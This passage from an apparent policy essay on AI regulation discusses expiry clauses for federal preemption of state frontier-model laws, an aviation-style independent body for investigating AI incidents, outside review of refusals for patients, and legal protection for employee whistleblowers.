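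Review and expiry clauses, which Romano recommends for financial laws, would help correct AI rules that Congress writes in a hurry. Which provisions expire matters more than when they do. If safety duties expire, companies can wait until the public loses interest and then lobby against renewal, which is the cycle Coffee describes. If only the override of state laws expires, as in the FRONTIER Act, companies have a reason to help Congress agree on something better. However, they would have less certainty about the rules, and three years is a long time to suspend state laws on frontier models when the models are improving this fast.

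An independent body could also investigate incidents. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but makes no rules, and courts cannot use its reports as evidence in damages suits. NASA runs a separate system through which pilots can report mistakes in confidence, usually without a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. A similar arrangement for AI would make disclosure less risky. Investigators would need access to company records and unreleased models, which companies would resist. The public would also learn less if reports were confidential, which might prevent the scandals that reformers count on.

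Complaint channels could relieve everyday grievances before they build up. A patient who can get a quick outside review of a refusal has less reason to want a drastic law, though this also reduces the public pressure that safety advocates might have used. Such reviews work only if people know about them, and so far few patients appeal. For severe risks, the companies' own staff are best placed to complain, because they may see a danger before anyone suffers from it. Legal protection for employees who speak up therefore matters more for these risks than a public hotline.
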